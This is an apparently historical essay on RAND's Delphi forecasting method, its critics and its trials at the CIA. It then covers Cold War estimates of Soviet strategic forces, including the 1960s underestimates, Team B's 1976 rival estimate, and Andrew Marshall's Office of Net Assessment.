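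Dalkey justified using the median by arguing that it is always at least as accurate as half of the panel. If the true date is later than the median, everyone who gave a date earlier than the median made a bigger error. If the true date is earlier, the same applies to everyone who gave a later date. This guarantee is modest, but it is useful to an official who has seven experts and does not know which one to trust.

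### Atomic bombs and American factories

Helmer and Dalkey first tried the method on a military question. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, RAND completed the secret report in November 1951. Dalkey later gave the date as 1953. Dalkey and Helmer described the procedure to readers outside the government only in 1963, in an abridged account titled *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

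The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in the physical vulnerability of targets, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They had to imagine a war in which the Soviet Union bombed American industry during the first month with 20-kiloton atomic bombs, about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. The organizers asked how many bombs, at minimum, would have to hit their targets to give an even chance of cutting American munitions output over two years to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. This question was narrower than the one heise online describes, which is how many bombs would destroy the United States.

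The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, and gave interviews. Helmer and Dalkey asked them how they had reached their numbers and what further data they wanted. They then passed on data and considerations that individual experts had raised, but tried to conceal the experts' estimates. In later Delphi studies, by contrast, the main feedback was the group's median and quartiles.

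The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to one. The final answers ranged from 167 to 360, a ratio of about two to one. But Helmer and Dalkey had corrected the final answers before reporting them, so the experts did not narrow the range entirely by themselves.

Most of the important assumptions about Soviet aims were built into the question. One was that a Soviet planner would attack factories, and another was that the war would then last long enough for munitions output to matter, as it had in the Second World War. The planner might instead have wanted to destroy American bombers on the ground, the danger that Wohlstetter studied soon afterward. The question also left out whether the Soviet Union could carry out such an attack. It had tested only three atomic bombs by the end of 1951, and its best bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way flights. The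 panel's four economists were well qualified to judge which factories mattered most, but much less qualified to judge whether the Soviet Union would bomb them.

Heise online reports that the Navy rejected the study and the Air Force welcomed it, because the Air Force thought bombing the Soviet Union was the only adequate reply to such an attack. Heise also claims that Wohlstetter based "The Delicate Balance of Terror" on the experiment. This is doubtful, since his article grew out of his work on the vulnerability of bombers and had little to do with munitions factories.

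### Forecasting the next fifty years

The method became famous through a much broader, unclassified study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Theodore Gordon, a rocket engineer and RAND consultant, and Helmer asked experts about developments up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were RAND consultants, so just over half came from the organization running the study.

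Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel began by listing 49 inventions that the world needed and might get within fifty years. In the next round, its members estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in various periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought it had a 50 percent chance of arriving. They then reported any consensus and asked those who disagreed for their reasons.

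The table gives some of the final forecasts and what happened.

| Forecast | Median year | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Controllers track airliners closely, but not every small aircraft |
| Wide use of drugs that change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Antidepressants became common by the 1990s, but the wording is too loose for a clear verdict |
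| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial fusion plant by 2026 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved by 2026 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | AI models reached roughly this standard in the mid-2020s |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved by 2026 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Doctors in Paris reported a successful gene therapy in 2000 |

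The gene-therapy forecast, made 36 years in advance, was remarkably good. The satellite forecast was also accurate, but engineers were already building such systems by 1964. In most of the large errors, experts expected difficult technologies too soon.

The space panel made the most extravagant forecasts. Gordon and Helmer reported that it expected a permanent moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. The experts agreed closely about the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to follow. The panel had assumed that the government would fund its plans, but NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, and after the Apollo landings the government did not pay for a moon base.

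The population panel made a different kind of error. It forecast about 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer pointed out that the panel's forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The extrapolation would have been closer, giving about 6.4 billion in 2000 at 2 percent a year, roughly the growth rate of the early 1960s.

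The panel on war estimated a 10 percent chance of another major war within ten years. It also proposed 42 ways of making war less likely. Larger Western conventional forces and better protection for retaliatory forces were near the top of the resulting list. RAND analysts had been recommending both for years. Because so many of the respondents were RAND people, the results may partly have reflected the organization's own views.

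### Machine intelligence and automation

Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The answers varied so widely that Gordon and Helmer asked instead when there would be a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150." The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

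Gordon and Helmer presented this as an example of how better wording can produce agreement, and the final version is certainly easier to judge. AI models met it about 35 years after the median date. The experts had also given years by which they were 90 percent sure various events would have happened, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50 percent years. That ratio would put the IQ machine at about 2011, which was still too early. But the experts had agreed on a much smaller achievement than the one in the original question. A machine could score 150 on a test of puzzles without being the most significant intelligence on earth. In 2026, leading AI models do far harder intellectual work than an IQ test requires, and people still disagree about the larger claim.

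The panel listed its other forecasts in order of their median dates, so several can be placed within a range of years. It expected stores to have direct links to banks, and lawyers to have automated searches of legal information, between 1974 and 1979. Both forecasts were broadly right. It also expected automatic translation with correct grammar in that period, but computers did not translate ordinary prose reliably until the 2010s and 2020s. The panel expected automated interpretation of medical symptoms between 1979 and 1990. Specialized programs existed by then, but doctors rarely used them, and general AI models did not become good at the task until the 2020s.

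The panel expected robots that could collect refuse, do housework and inspect sewers to arrive in the same years, no later than a machine with a very high IQ. Instead, machines could answer IQ test questions before robots could do most of these menial jobs. In 2026 robots do some of this work, but people still do most of it.

The experts also expected office automation to displace a quarter of the work force between 1974 and 1979. Almost all of them considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third predicted social upheavals. Computers did change office work, but American employment grew strongly in the late 1970s. The panel may have been wrong about the economy as well as the machines, because it seems to have allowed little for new jobs, even though it rated creating new kinds of employment as the best remedy.

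### What agreement meant

Agreement increased on most of the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated. On average, the range containing the middle half of the answers ended about five-eighths as wide as it started. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) likewise found that a wide spread of answers usually narrowed with each round.

A range of forecasts could narrow for several reasons. An expert might have learned something, or might have moved toward the median to avoid writing an explanation. The question might also have changed, as it did for the IQ machine and for personality drugs. The experts first gave a median of 2050 for popular use of "personality control drugs." Gordon and Helmer reworded the item to cover any widely accepted nonnarcotic drug, other than alcohol, that produced specific changes in personality. The median fell to 2000 and then to 1983. It would be hard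 to attribute the whole 67-year shift to experts changing their minds. Gordon and Helmer admitted that new panel members, as well as the new wording, might have contributed to such changes.

The range also measured only disagreement among the experts. Gordon and Helmer found that it was usually about as wide as the number of years until the median date, with the median a third of the way along. For an event 30 years away, half of the experts would typically give dates between 20 and 50 years away. This did not mean that the event had an even chance of happening in that period, though a reader could easily take it that way. If all the experts had misunderstood fusion in the same way, the range would have been narrow and the forecast still wrong.

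Dalkey studied accuracy directly in 1968. He could not wait decades to check forecasts, so he asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate numbers they did not know but he could look up in an almanac. In ten experiments, 14 groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. A group's median answer improved more often than it worsened after anonymous feedback, but the reverse was true after face-to-face discussion.

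Accuracy improved with group size up to 29 members. Questions on which the students disagreed widely at first tended to produce larger errors, so an organizer could learn something about the likely error from the first round, before feedback pushed the answers together. The students' ratings of their own knowledge also helped indicate the likely error when Dalkey combined them into a group rating.

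These results supported Delphi over a committee, but they were much weaker evidence about forecasting. A student guessing the length of a river has usually seen similar facts, while an engineer guessing the date of fusion power may have nothing comparable to draw on. The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971) summarizes Dalkey's work with almanac questions as showing that without relevant facts, repeated rounds reduced the spread of answers "but with no improvement in error." Dalkey's own summary was more favorable, reporting that feedback usually helped. The two summaries are compatible if most of the benefit came from information and only a little from seeing other people's numbers.

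The sociologist Christian Dayé made a related argument in his 2018 history of the method. He writes that its inventors treated Delphi first as a technique, then as a scientific method and finally as a general-purpose tool. They kept interpreting the narrowing of answers as consensus, which he thinks was no longer justified once Delphi had become a tool. The 1951 experiment supports his argument. Its experts received one another's considerations but, as far as possible, not one another's estimates. They therefore had little opportunity simply to follow the majority, whereas experts in the later studies knew exactly where the majority stood.

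Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that not every panelist was competent on every question, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons. They also said that the method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

One panelist raised a problem that matters especially for defense. Publishing a forecast may make an event more or less likely, so the panelist wondered whether anyone could state the event's probability without circular reasoning.

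Gordon and Helmer answered with a short mathematical argument. Let f(x) be the probability that the event will happen if the organizers announce a probability of x. An announcement is consistent when f(x) = x. If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as when a warning prompts people to prevent it, exactly one value of x is consistent. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, at least one value is. A forecaster can therefore give an honest probability that remains correct after people react to it.

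Forecasts that affect funding are more worrying when more than one number could prove correct. Suppose the Air Force will pay for a new engine only if a panel thinks it is likely to work. If the panel announces a 10 percent chance, the Air Force spends nothing, and the chance really is 10 percent. If the panel announces 80 percent, the Air Force pays, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Either forecast would be correct, so the panel would in effect be deciding whether to build the engine.

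Gordon and Helmer did not believe that their own study would affect events in this way. But their weapons panel considered the effect of money, and its estimates implied that a crash program would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons.

### Sackman's critique

By 1974 organizations in the United States, Western Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan had published hundreds of Delphi studies. That April RAND issued *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a severe attack on the method it had invented. Sackman examined about 150 of the studies under an Air Force contract. His colleague Barry Boehm had started the project because he thought an evaluation was long overdue.

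Harold Sackman compared Delphi with the professional standards that psychologists applied to questionnaires and experiments. He found that organizers chose "experts" without a clear definition and that others could not repeat the selection. The organizers also asked vague questions and accepted snap judgments on complicated issues. Experts' opinions were often no different from laymen's. He described the agreement Delphi produced as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus." Above all, hardly anyone compared the answers with what later happened. He recommended that government and business stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

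Joseph Coates, a specialist in technology assessment, replied in 1975 that Sackman had missed the point. In his view, people used Delphi to obtain considered judgment, which they should not expect to meet the standards for scientific data. Peter Goldschmidt argued in the same year that Sackman had blamed the method for the faults of badly run studies. Gordon and Helmer had defended Delphi ten years earlier by arguing that officials would rely on intuition about the distant future in any case, and that most objections to the method applied even more strongly to less systematic ways of collecting intuition.

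Sackman was right about the lack of checking. Coates's reply works for a panel exploring a problem, but not for one that publishes 1986 as the date of fusion power, since a date is either right or wrong. But Sackman's recommendation went further than his evidence. He acknowledged that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he had not compared Delphi systematically with other forecasting methods. A planner who gave up Delphi on his advice would probably have gone back to a committee, and Dalkey had found in his experiments that committees did worse.

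The Air Force had little reason to suppress the critique. It had paid for research on Delphi and tried the method in pilot studies, but no weapons program depended on it. Sackman thanked his colleagues for two "lively" seminars on the draft and said he had been free to reach his own conclusions.

### Delphi in defense and intelligence

There is no clear evidence that a Delphi study changed an American defense budget in these years. The Air Force and the Navy reacted differently to the 1951 experiment, but no purchase is known to have followed. Dalkey mentioned pilot forecasts by the Air Force's Office of Aerospace Research and by Systems Command but described no resulting decision. Four months after Sackman's critique, the Air Force ordered its next broad forecast, New Horizons II, which relied on panels of staff officers. By then Helmer and Gordon had left to help found the Institute for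 the Future, a forecasting organization, and much of the demand for Delphi studies came from industry and civilian agencies.

The CIA tried the Delphi method between November 1970 and April 1971. Employees from various backgrounds judged what priority the Soviet Union would give to improving 43 military capabilities over the next 5 to 15 years. The organizers arranged the capabilities as a tree. They divided strategic warfare into four missions (strike, logistics, intelligence and defense), each mission into tasks, and each task into specific objectives such as antiballistic missiles.

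Participants gave every option at a branching point a priority of up to 100. The organizers then multiplied the priorities along each path. The score for antiballistic missiles, for example, was the product of the priorities for defense, active air defense and the missiles themselves. Antiballistic missiles came first in the organizers' preferred ranking. Antiaircraft systems, early warning and the ability to destroy American submarines and land-based missiles were also near the top.

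The average range of the middle half of answers fell from 39 points in the first round to 31 in the second. But the ranking depended heavily on how it was calculated. The organizers had begun with a procedure from Honeywell, an electronics company, that turned the numbers at each branching point into shares adding up to one. Logistics had only two tasks, while the other missions had three each, so each logistics task received a larger share. As a result, sealift came fifth out of 43, although about 60 percent of the participants had ranked logistics last among the four missions. The organizers called this "disturbing" and tried other formulas.

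The choice of formula mattered even more in the third round, when the participants considered possible arms-control agreements. One was a treaty that limited only antiballistic missiles. The Honeywell procedure still put antiballistic missiles first in the ranking of what the experts thought the Soviet Union would do under that treaty, but multiplying the participants' original numbers put them eleventh. The Honeywell procedure had converted the numbers into shares, which discarded information about how high they were. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in May 1972, nine months after the date of the report.

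The CIA warned readers that the findings came from a particular method and were not the agency's coordinated opinion. The organizers intended the findings as material for later studies of Soviet weapons. Some of the rankings look reasonable in hindsight, since the Soviet Union kept investing heavily in air defense and built missiles that could threaten American silos. But a forecast of priorities is much harder to check than a forecast of missile numbers, and the employees ranked objectives the organizers had already chosen.

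*The Delphi Technique*, an article the National Security Agency later released, argues that Delphi was particularly poorly suited to intelligence work. It points out that the people with detailed technical knowledge were usually too junior to make the broad judgments, while their superiors depended on others for the facts. A Navy specialist could say what an electronic intelligence source was worth to the Navy but not to the Air Force. The method also did not require anyone to look for new evidence, so a widespread mistake could easily survive every round. If RAND had polled American missile analysts in 1958, they would probably have converged on several hundred Soviet ICBMs, a mistake that new evidence from satellite photographs later corrected.

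## Team B and the Office of Net Assessment: rival assessments of Soviet power

After overestimating the Soviet ICBM force during the missile gap, American intelligence agencies underestimated how fast it would grow for most of the 1960s. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* puts the force at 209 operational launchers in the mid-1960s and 1,371 by mid-1970.

In 1976 critics of the intelligence agencies' forecasts of Soviet power obtained a rival estimate from outside experts, who became known as Team B. The Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office founded in 1973, was a more lasting alternative to the agencies' estimates. Its staff compared Soviet forces with American ones instead of assessing Soviet forces alone.

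### The underestimates of the 1960s

The agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces almost every year. The table shows some of their long-range forecasts of ICBM launchers.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Agencies' forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
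| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Forecasts for the next year or two were usually accurate because satellites could photograph missile silos under construction. Beyond that, the agencies had to guess at Soviet plans. They assumed that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and that a few hundred well-protected missiles would provide one. In 1964 they agreed that the Soviet Union would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers.

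Budget interests cannot explain this underestimate. The Air Force had the most to gain from a high forecast, and in June 1961 it predicted as many as 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966. In 1964, even the Air Force expected only 600 to 900 by mid-1970.

Garthoff finds the agencies' view hard to understand because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet it had decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders held an American theory of deterrence, but they would have done better to expect those leaders to act as the American government had.

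Critics later called this kind of error mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as one's own side does. A clearer example was the forecast of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually deployed 709. American analysts considered these regions "peripheral," and in 1963 they admitted they had trouble understanding why the Soviet Union gave them such priority. Soviet leaders, who had NATO's nuclear-armed aircraft close to their borders, did not consider the regions peripheral.

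In 1969 the agencies finally concluded that the Soviet Union wanted at least rough parity, and they also came under direct political pressure. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had said publicly that a version of the large SS-9 missile carried several warheads that could strike separate targets, and the CIA disagreed. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked CIA director Richard Helms to "clarify" the CIA's view. Helms had the wording revised but kept the finding, which was correct. A few months later, Laird's office objected to a paragraph stating that the Soviet Union could not attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms deleted it, and the State Department put it back as a dissent.

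In 1972 the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers on both sides. American debate then shifted from the number of Soviet missiles to their quality and the intentions behind them. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, whose RAND study had changed the basing of American bombers, compared the forecasts of successive defense secretaries with what the Soviet Union had built. He concluded that the government had systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployments. He was right about the 1960s, but his comparison began in 1962, so it left out the overestimates of the missile gap years and made the errors look more one-sided than they were.

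### The request for a rival estimate

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a part-time group of private citizens who reviewed intelligence work for the White House, took up the complaint. Several members thought the 1974 and 1975 estimates were too complacent. They proposed that a more skeptical outside group write its own estimate from the same secret evidence the government's analysts used. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The approach, meant to let each team test the other's conclusions, became known as competitive analysis.

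Some of the board's members were then helping to organize the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against SALT and détente, the easing of relations with the Soviet Union. The request therefore came from people who wanted to change policy, whereas the Air Force had usually commissioned forecasts to help decide what to buy or to justify buying it.

The government's own analysts, known as Team A, wrote the regular estimate during the summer and fall of 1976. Team B had three panels. Two studied physical questions that further tests and photographs could help settle: the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and Soviet defenses against low-flying bombers. The third, on Soviet strategic objectives, had to judge what a small group of leaders in Moscow wanted, which satellite photographs could not show.

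Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel on objectives. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report in 1957. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organizers had deliberately chosen people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Nobody appointed a panel with a less alarming view.

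Pipes and his colleagues accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or wrongly assuming that Soviet leaders shared the American belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. They argued that its analysts made this mistake because they relied too much on hard data, such as photographs and missile tests, and neglected what Soviet officers wrote about fighting and winning such a war.

### What Team B predicted

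The panel on objectives also made many claims about weapons, which are easier to check than its claims about intentions. Garthoff compares the weapons claims with later evidence.

| Team B's claim in 1976 | Later finding |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| The Backfire had the range to threaten the United States | Its range was considerably shorter than Team B thought, and Soviet units trained to use it in Europe and Asia |
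| The SS-18 and SS-19 ICBMs were accurate enough to endanger American missile silos | Team B had overestimated their accuracy |
| The Soviet Union would field a mobile missile-defense system | It did not |
| The CIA was wrong to expect only a small force of SS-16 mobile ICBMs | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| The Soviet Union might turn its mobile SS-20 missiles into ICBMs | It converted none |
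| The civilian economy was unlikely to limit the growth of Soviet strategic forces | Growth in military spending had already slowed |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He had worked on CIA estimates in the 1950s and later helped negotiate the first SALT agreement, so he was not a neutral observer. But the count of Backfires does not depend on his politics, and all the errors in the table exaggerated the threat.

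Team B's error about submarine detection was worse than a wrong forecast, because the team treated a lack of evidence as cause for concern. American missile submarines were safe mainly because the Soviet navy could not find them. They were very quiet, which made them hard to detect with sonar, but Soviet scientists were also studying other methods, such as detecting the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water. The CIA had no evidence of a working Soviet system of this kind. Team B suggested that one might already be in secret use, but no such system ever threatened the American submarines.

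This argument is wrong because failing to find signs of a system should normally lower the estimated probability that it exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system exists, and that a search would find signs of a real system half the time. In 100 such cases, the search would find nothing in the 80 cases without a system and in 10 of the 20 cases with one. The system would therefore exist in 10 of the 90 cases where the search found nothing, so the analyst should lower the probability from 20 percent to about 11 percent. If the Soviet Union was good at hiding things, the probability should fall by less. It should rise only if signs of a system were more likely to appear when none existed than when one did.

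Strategic Air Command officers had reasoned the same way when they suspected that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barns and monasteries. Team B had a better excuse, because a detection system is much easier to hide than a missile base.

Team B also described the large Soviet civil defense program of shelters and evacuation plans as part of a design to fight and win a nuclear war. CIA analysts later estimated that an American attack would immediately kill about 85 million people if the Soviets had made little or no preparation, 60 million if everyone reached the urban shelters, and 15 million if the government had also evacuated the cities. The program could have saved many lives, but even the prospect of 15 million deaths would not have made Soviet leaders eager for war.

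The panel's broadest claim was that Soviet leaders might "well expect" enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. Because the claim was about expectations, the absence of a challenge does not disprove it. But Soviet intelligence went on alert in 1981 for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO, which leaders who felt superior would have had less reason to fear. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing large cuts in nuclear weapons.

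### The CIA's review of its own forecasts

In April 1989 CIA analysts completed a secret review of U.S. intelligence agencies' forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces. They found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its weapons. Of 17 new or improved systems, the agencies had overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated only one.

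The agencies' worst forecast was for a new heavy bomber. In 1972 they expected it in 1978, and they kept postponing the date until the aircraft appeared in small numbers in 1988. In 1975 they also forecast that the Soviet Union would replace 94 percent of its old heavy bombers by 1985, but it replaced about 15 percent, with newer versions of one of the old models.

The agencies' forecasts of Soviet warheads were better at first. From 1970 to 1977 the actual number fell within their forecast ranges, although the ranges were sometimes very wide. From 1978 to 1985 it fell below even the bottom of the range. After the United States failed to ratify a second SALT agreement in 1979, the agencies prepared forecasts of what the Soviet Union would deploy if it ignored the agreement's limits. These higher forecasts suggested a much larger buildup than the one that took place.

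Thirteen annual errors in the same direction were probably not due to chance. But each estimate drew on the one before it, so the errors were not independent. The agencies may also have been trying too hard to avoid another underestimate. Garthoff suggests they did this with missile accuracy, which they underestimated in the early 1970s and overestimated from 1977 to 1980.

The accuracy of Soviet missiles mattered because it affected when they might be able to destroy most of the American Minuteman ICBMs in their silos. In early 1974 the agencies expected a serious threat by 1982. In 1978, after the latest Soviet missiles had done better than expected in tests, they moved the date up to 1980 or 1981. In 1983 they discovered that they had misjudged the accuracy, and soon afterward they changed the date to the early 1990s.

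The agencies' errors after 1976 resembled Team B's but were usually smaller. Garthoff argues that the agencies raised their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy because of missile tests, not Team B. The timing of the tests, in late 1977 and early 1978, supports his argument.

### Whether Team B improved the estimates

The best defense of Team B is that it exposed mirror-imaging in the CIA's work. The agencies had projected American ideas onto the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and Soviet military writers did take seriously the possibility of winning a nuclear war. The CIA's analysts had missed a buildup of more than 1,000 missiles, so they had good reason to let outsiders question their assumptions.

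But Team B replaced one untested assumption with another, that Soviet military writing showed what the leaders would do, although officers everywhere plan to win the wars they might have to fight. Team B also said that the Soviet buildup exceeded what deterrence required. Garthoff points out that by this standard the American arsenal, which had more warheads, did too.

The Office of Net Assessment later paid for a study in which researchers interviewed former Soviet officers and officials. They reported in 1995 that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war. They also found that the Soviet arms industry had often pushed through more weapons than the armed forces wanted. Team A and Team B had both tried to infer the leaders' strategy from the number of missiles, but some missiles may have existed mainly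 because manufacturers wanted to keep producing them. The interviewees had reasons to make themselves look peaceful, so their testimony is not conclusive.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 and criticized the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives. It thought this choice had determined the result in advance, which seems right. General Putt and Trevor Gardner had also chosen panels that were likely to agree with them, but the Air Force could test their panels' advice by building something, while Pipes's panel could go on believing in Soviet plans for victory whatever the satellites showed.

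Garthoff writes that the government needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C.'" A panel that expected the economy to limit Soviet military power would have made the 1976 exercise a fairer test. That panel might also have been wrong, but the president would have seen how much the conclusions depended on the choice of experts.

### The next estimate and the Reagan buildup

The agencies issued their regular estimate on December 21, 1976, and Team B's main conclusions soon reached the newspapers. The CIA now wrote in the estimate that Soviet leaders hoped their nuclear forces would give them more freedom in foreign policy. The armed services, which had said something similar in a dissent two years earlier, now went further and described the buildup as part of a Soviet effort to dominate the world. The State Department dissented in the other direction and doubted that Soviet leaders expected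 any advantage large enough to change their behavior.

Garthoff thinks Team B encouraged the Air Force's intelligence chiefs and made the CIA more cautious in its wording, but had little other effect on the estimates. Even that effect did not last, and by March 1980 the CIA was again describing the two sides as approximately equal in nuclear strength.

Team B had more influence through politics. Pipes and Nitze were prominent in the Committee on the Present Danger, which Ronald Reagan joined in 1979. Reagan campaigned for president on the need to close a "window of vulnerability," when Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American Minuteman missiles. As president, he appointed dozens of the committee's members, including Pipes, who joined the White House staff, and William Casey, who became director of central intelligence.

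It is hard to say how much of the Reagan buildup would have happened without Team B. Defense spending had begun to rise under President Carter, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 frightened many people who had never heard of Pipes. The official estimates also supported the idea of a window of vulnerability. When Pipes asked what the CIA had done with Team B's report, the administration did not follow up.

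Officials under both Carter and Reagan justified larger budgets partly by citing estimates that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that it had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. After the CIA reported this to Congress in 1983, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger stopped mentioning the subject, and the U.S. military buildup continued.

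The window of vulnerability lost its importance in a similar way. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, pointed out that American submarines and bombers could retaliate even if the Minuteman missiles were in danger, as CIA analysts had ten years earlier. The commission still recommended building 100 of the new MX missiles and putting them in existing Minuteman silos, although supporters of the MX had originally argued that the country needed it because those silos were vulnerable.

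### Andrew Marshall's office

Andrew Marshall, an economist who had spent more than twenty years at RAND, became the first director of net assessment in November 1973 and stayed until January 2015, when he was 93. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an admiring article from the Washington research institute CNAS, traces the office to an agreement between Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger. Marshall had about a dozen staff and hired outside researchers for much of the work. He sent his reports directly to the department's leaders so that other offices could not weaken them.

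Net assessment is a long-term comparison of both sides' military strengths, weaknesses and trends. In a threat estimate, the secretary might read that the Soviet Union and its allies had twice as many tanks in Europe as NATO. For a net assessment, an analyst would also examine the crews' training, NATO's antitank weapons and the distance that Soviet reinforcements had to travel. The analyst would also ask how the balance had changed over ten or twenty years and whether Soviet generals thought twice as many tanks was enough. Marshall had no fixed formula. He preferred to identify problems and opportunities and leave the secretary to decide what to do about them.

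The armed services did not want the CIA to make such comparisons. In the estimate of March 1980, Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, tried to show what Soviet forces could accomplish against American ones. This made the Soviet Union look less formidable than a list of its weapons did. The military intelligence chiefs objected that only the Defense Department should evaluate American forces. Later that year, the two sides could not agree on the next estimate and issued separate conclusions. Turner replied that the Defense Department should not "control all comparisons of the effectiveness of its forces." In the early 1980s, the two sides settled the dispute by keeping net assessments out of the National Intelligence Estimates and having the CIA work more closely with Marshall's office.

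The settlement put the Defense Department in charge of assessing how its own forces compared with the enemy's, although it was asking Congress for money to improve its forces. Marshall was independent of the armed services, but he still worked for the Secretary of Defense.

### The cost of Soviet defense

Marshall's longest argument with the CIA was about the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military. The published Soviet defense budget was useless, so CIA analysts counted Soviet forces and weapons and estimated what each would cost in rubles. They then divided the total by their estimate of the whole economy. In the early 1970s they put the share at roughly 6 to 8 percent.

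Marshall and Schlesinger thought this was much too low. In 1976 new evidence about Soviet prices led the CIA to raise its figure to between 11 and 13 percent. The analysts had learned that Soviet factories were less efficient than they had thought, so the same number of tanks and missiles took more of the country's resources. The new figure was at least as good a sign of Soviet weakness as of a greater threat, though some people took it as proof of the threat.

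Marshall still thought the CIA's estimate of the defense share of the Soviet economy was too low. He believed that the agency had overestimated the size of the economy and left out costs such as aid to allies and preparations for wartime production. In an invented example, defense spending of 12 billion rubles in an economy of 100 billion is a share of 12 percent. If the economy is really 75 billion and the omitted costs add 3 billion to defense spending, the share is 15 billion out of 75 billion, or 20 percent.

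In 1990 Gorbachev said that the military took 18 percent of national income, a narrower measure of the economy than the CIA used. His statement suggests that Marshall was closer to the truth, but Soviet accounts were so poor that nobody can give an exact figure. If Marshall was right, Team B was probably wrong to dismiss the economy as a limit on Soviet forces, because a country that devotes a fifth of its output to defense cannot easily devote much more.

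### Competitive strategies

The Soviet defense burden also mattered to Marshall because he thought the United States could increase it. In a 1972 RAND report, he had proposed treating the arms race as a long competition between two governments with limited money. He wanted American planners to look for areas where the United States had a lasting advantage and a Soviet response would be expensive. Weinberger adopted the idea in 1986 under the name "competitive strategies."

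The standard example was the bomber. The Soviet Union had an enormous border to defend and had suffered a devastating surprise attack in 1941. If the United States kept building bombers that could fly under Soviet radar, Soviet leaders would probably keep spending heavily on radars, fighters and antiaircraft missiles, none of which could attack the United States.

Soviet leaders spent heavily on air defense, but it is hard to know how much of that spending American bombers caused. American analysts were puzzled that the Soviet Union kept investing in defenses that worked badly against the Strategic Air Command. Garthoff explains that the defenses also had to deal with aircraft from other NATO members and from countries in the Middle East and Asia. The Soviet Union might therefore have bought many of these defenses even if the United States had stopped building bombers. The Air Force had also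 wanted new bombers long before anyone recommended them as a way to strain the Soviet budget.

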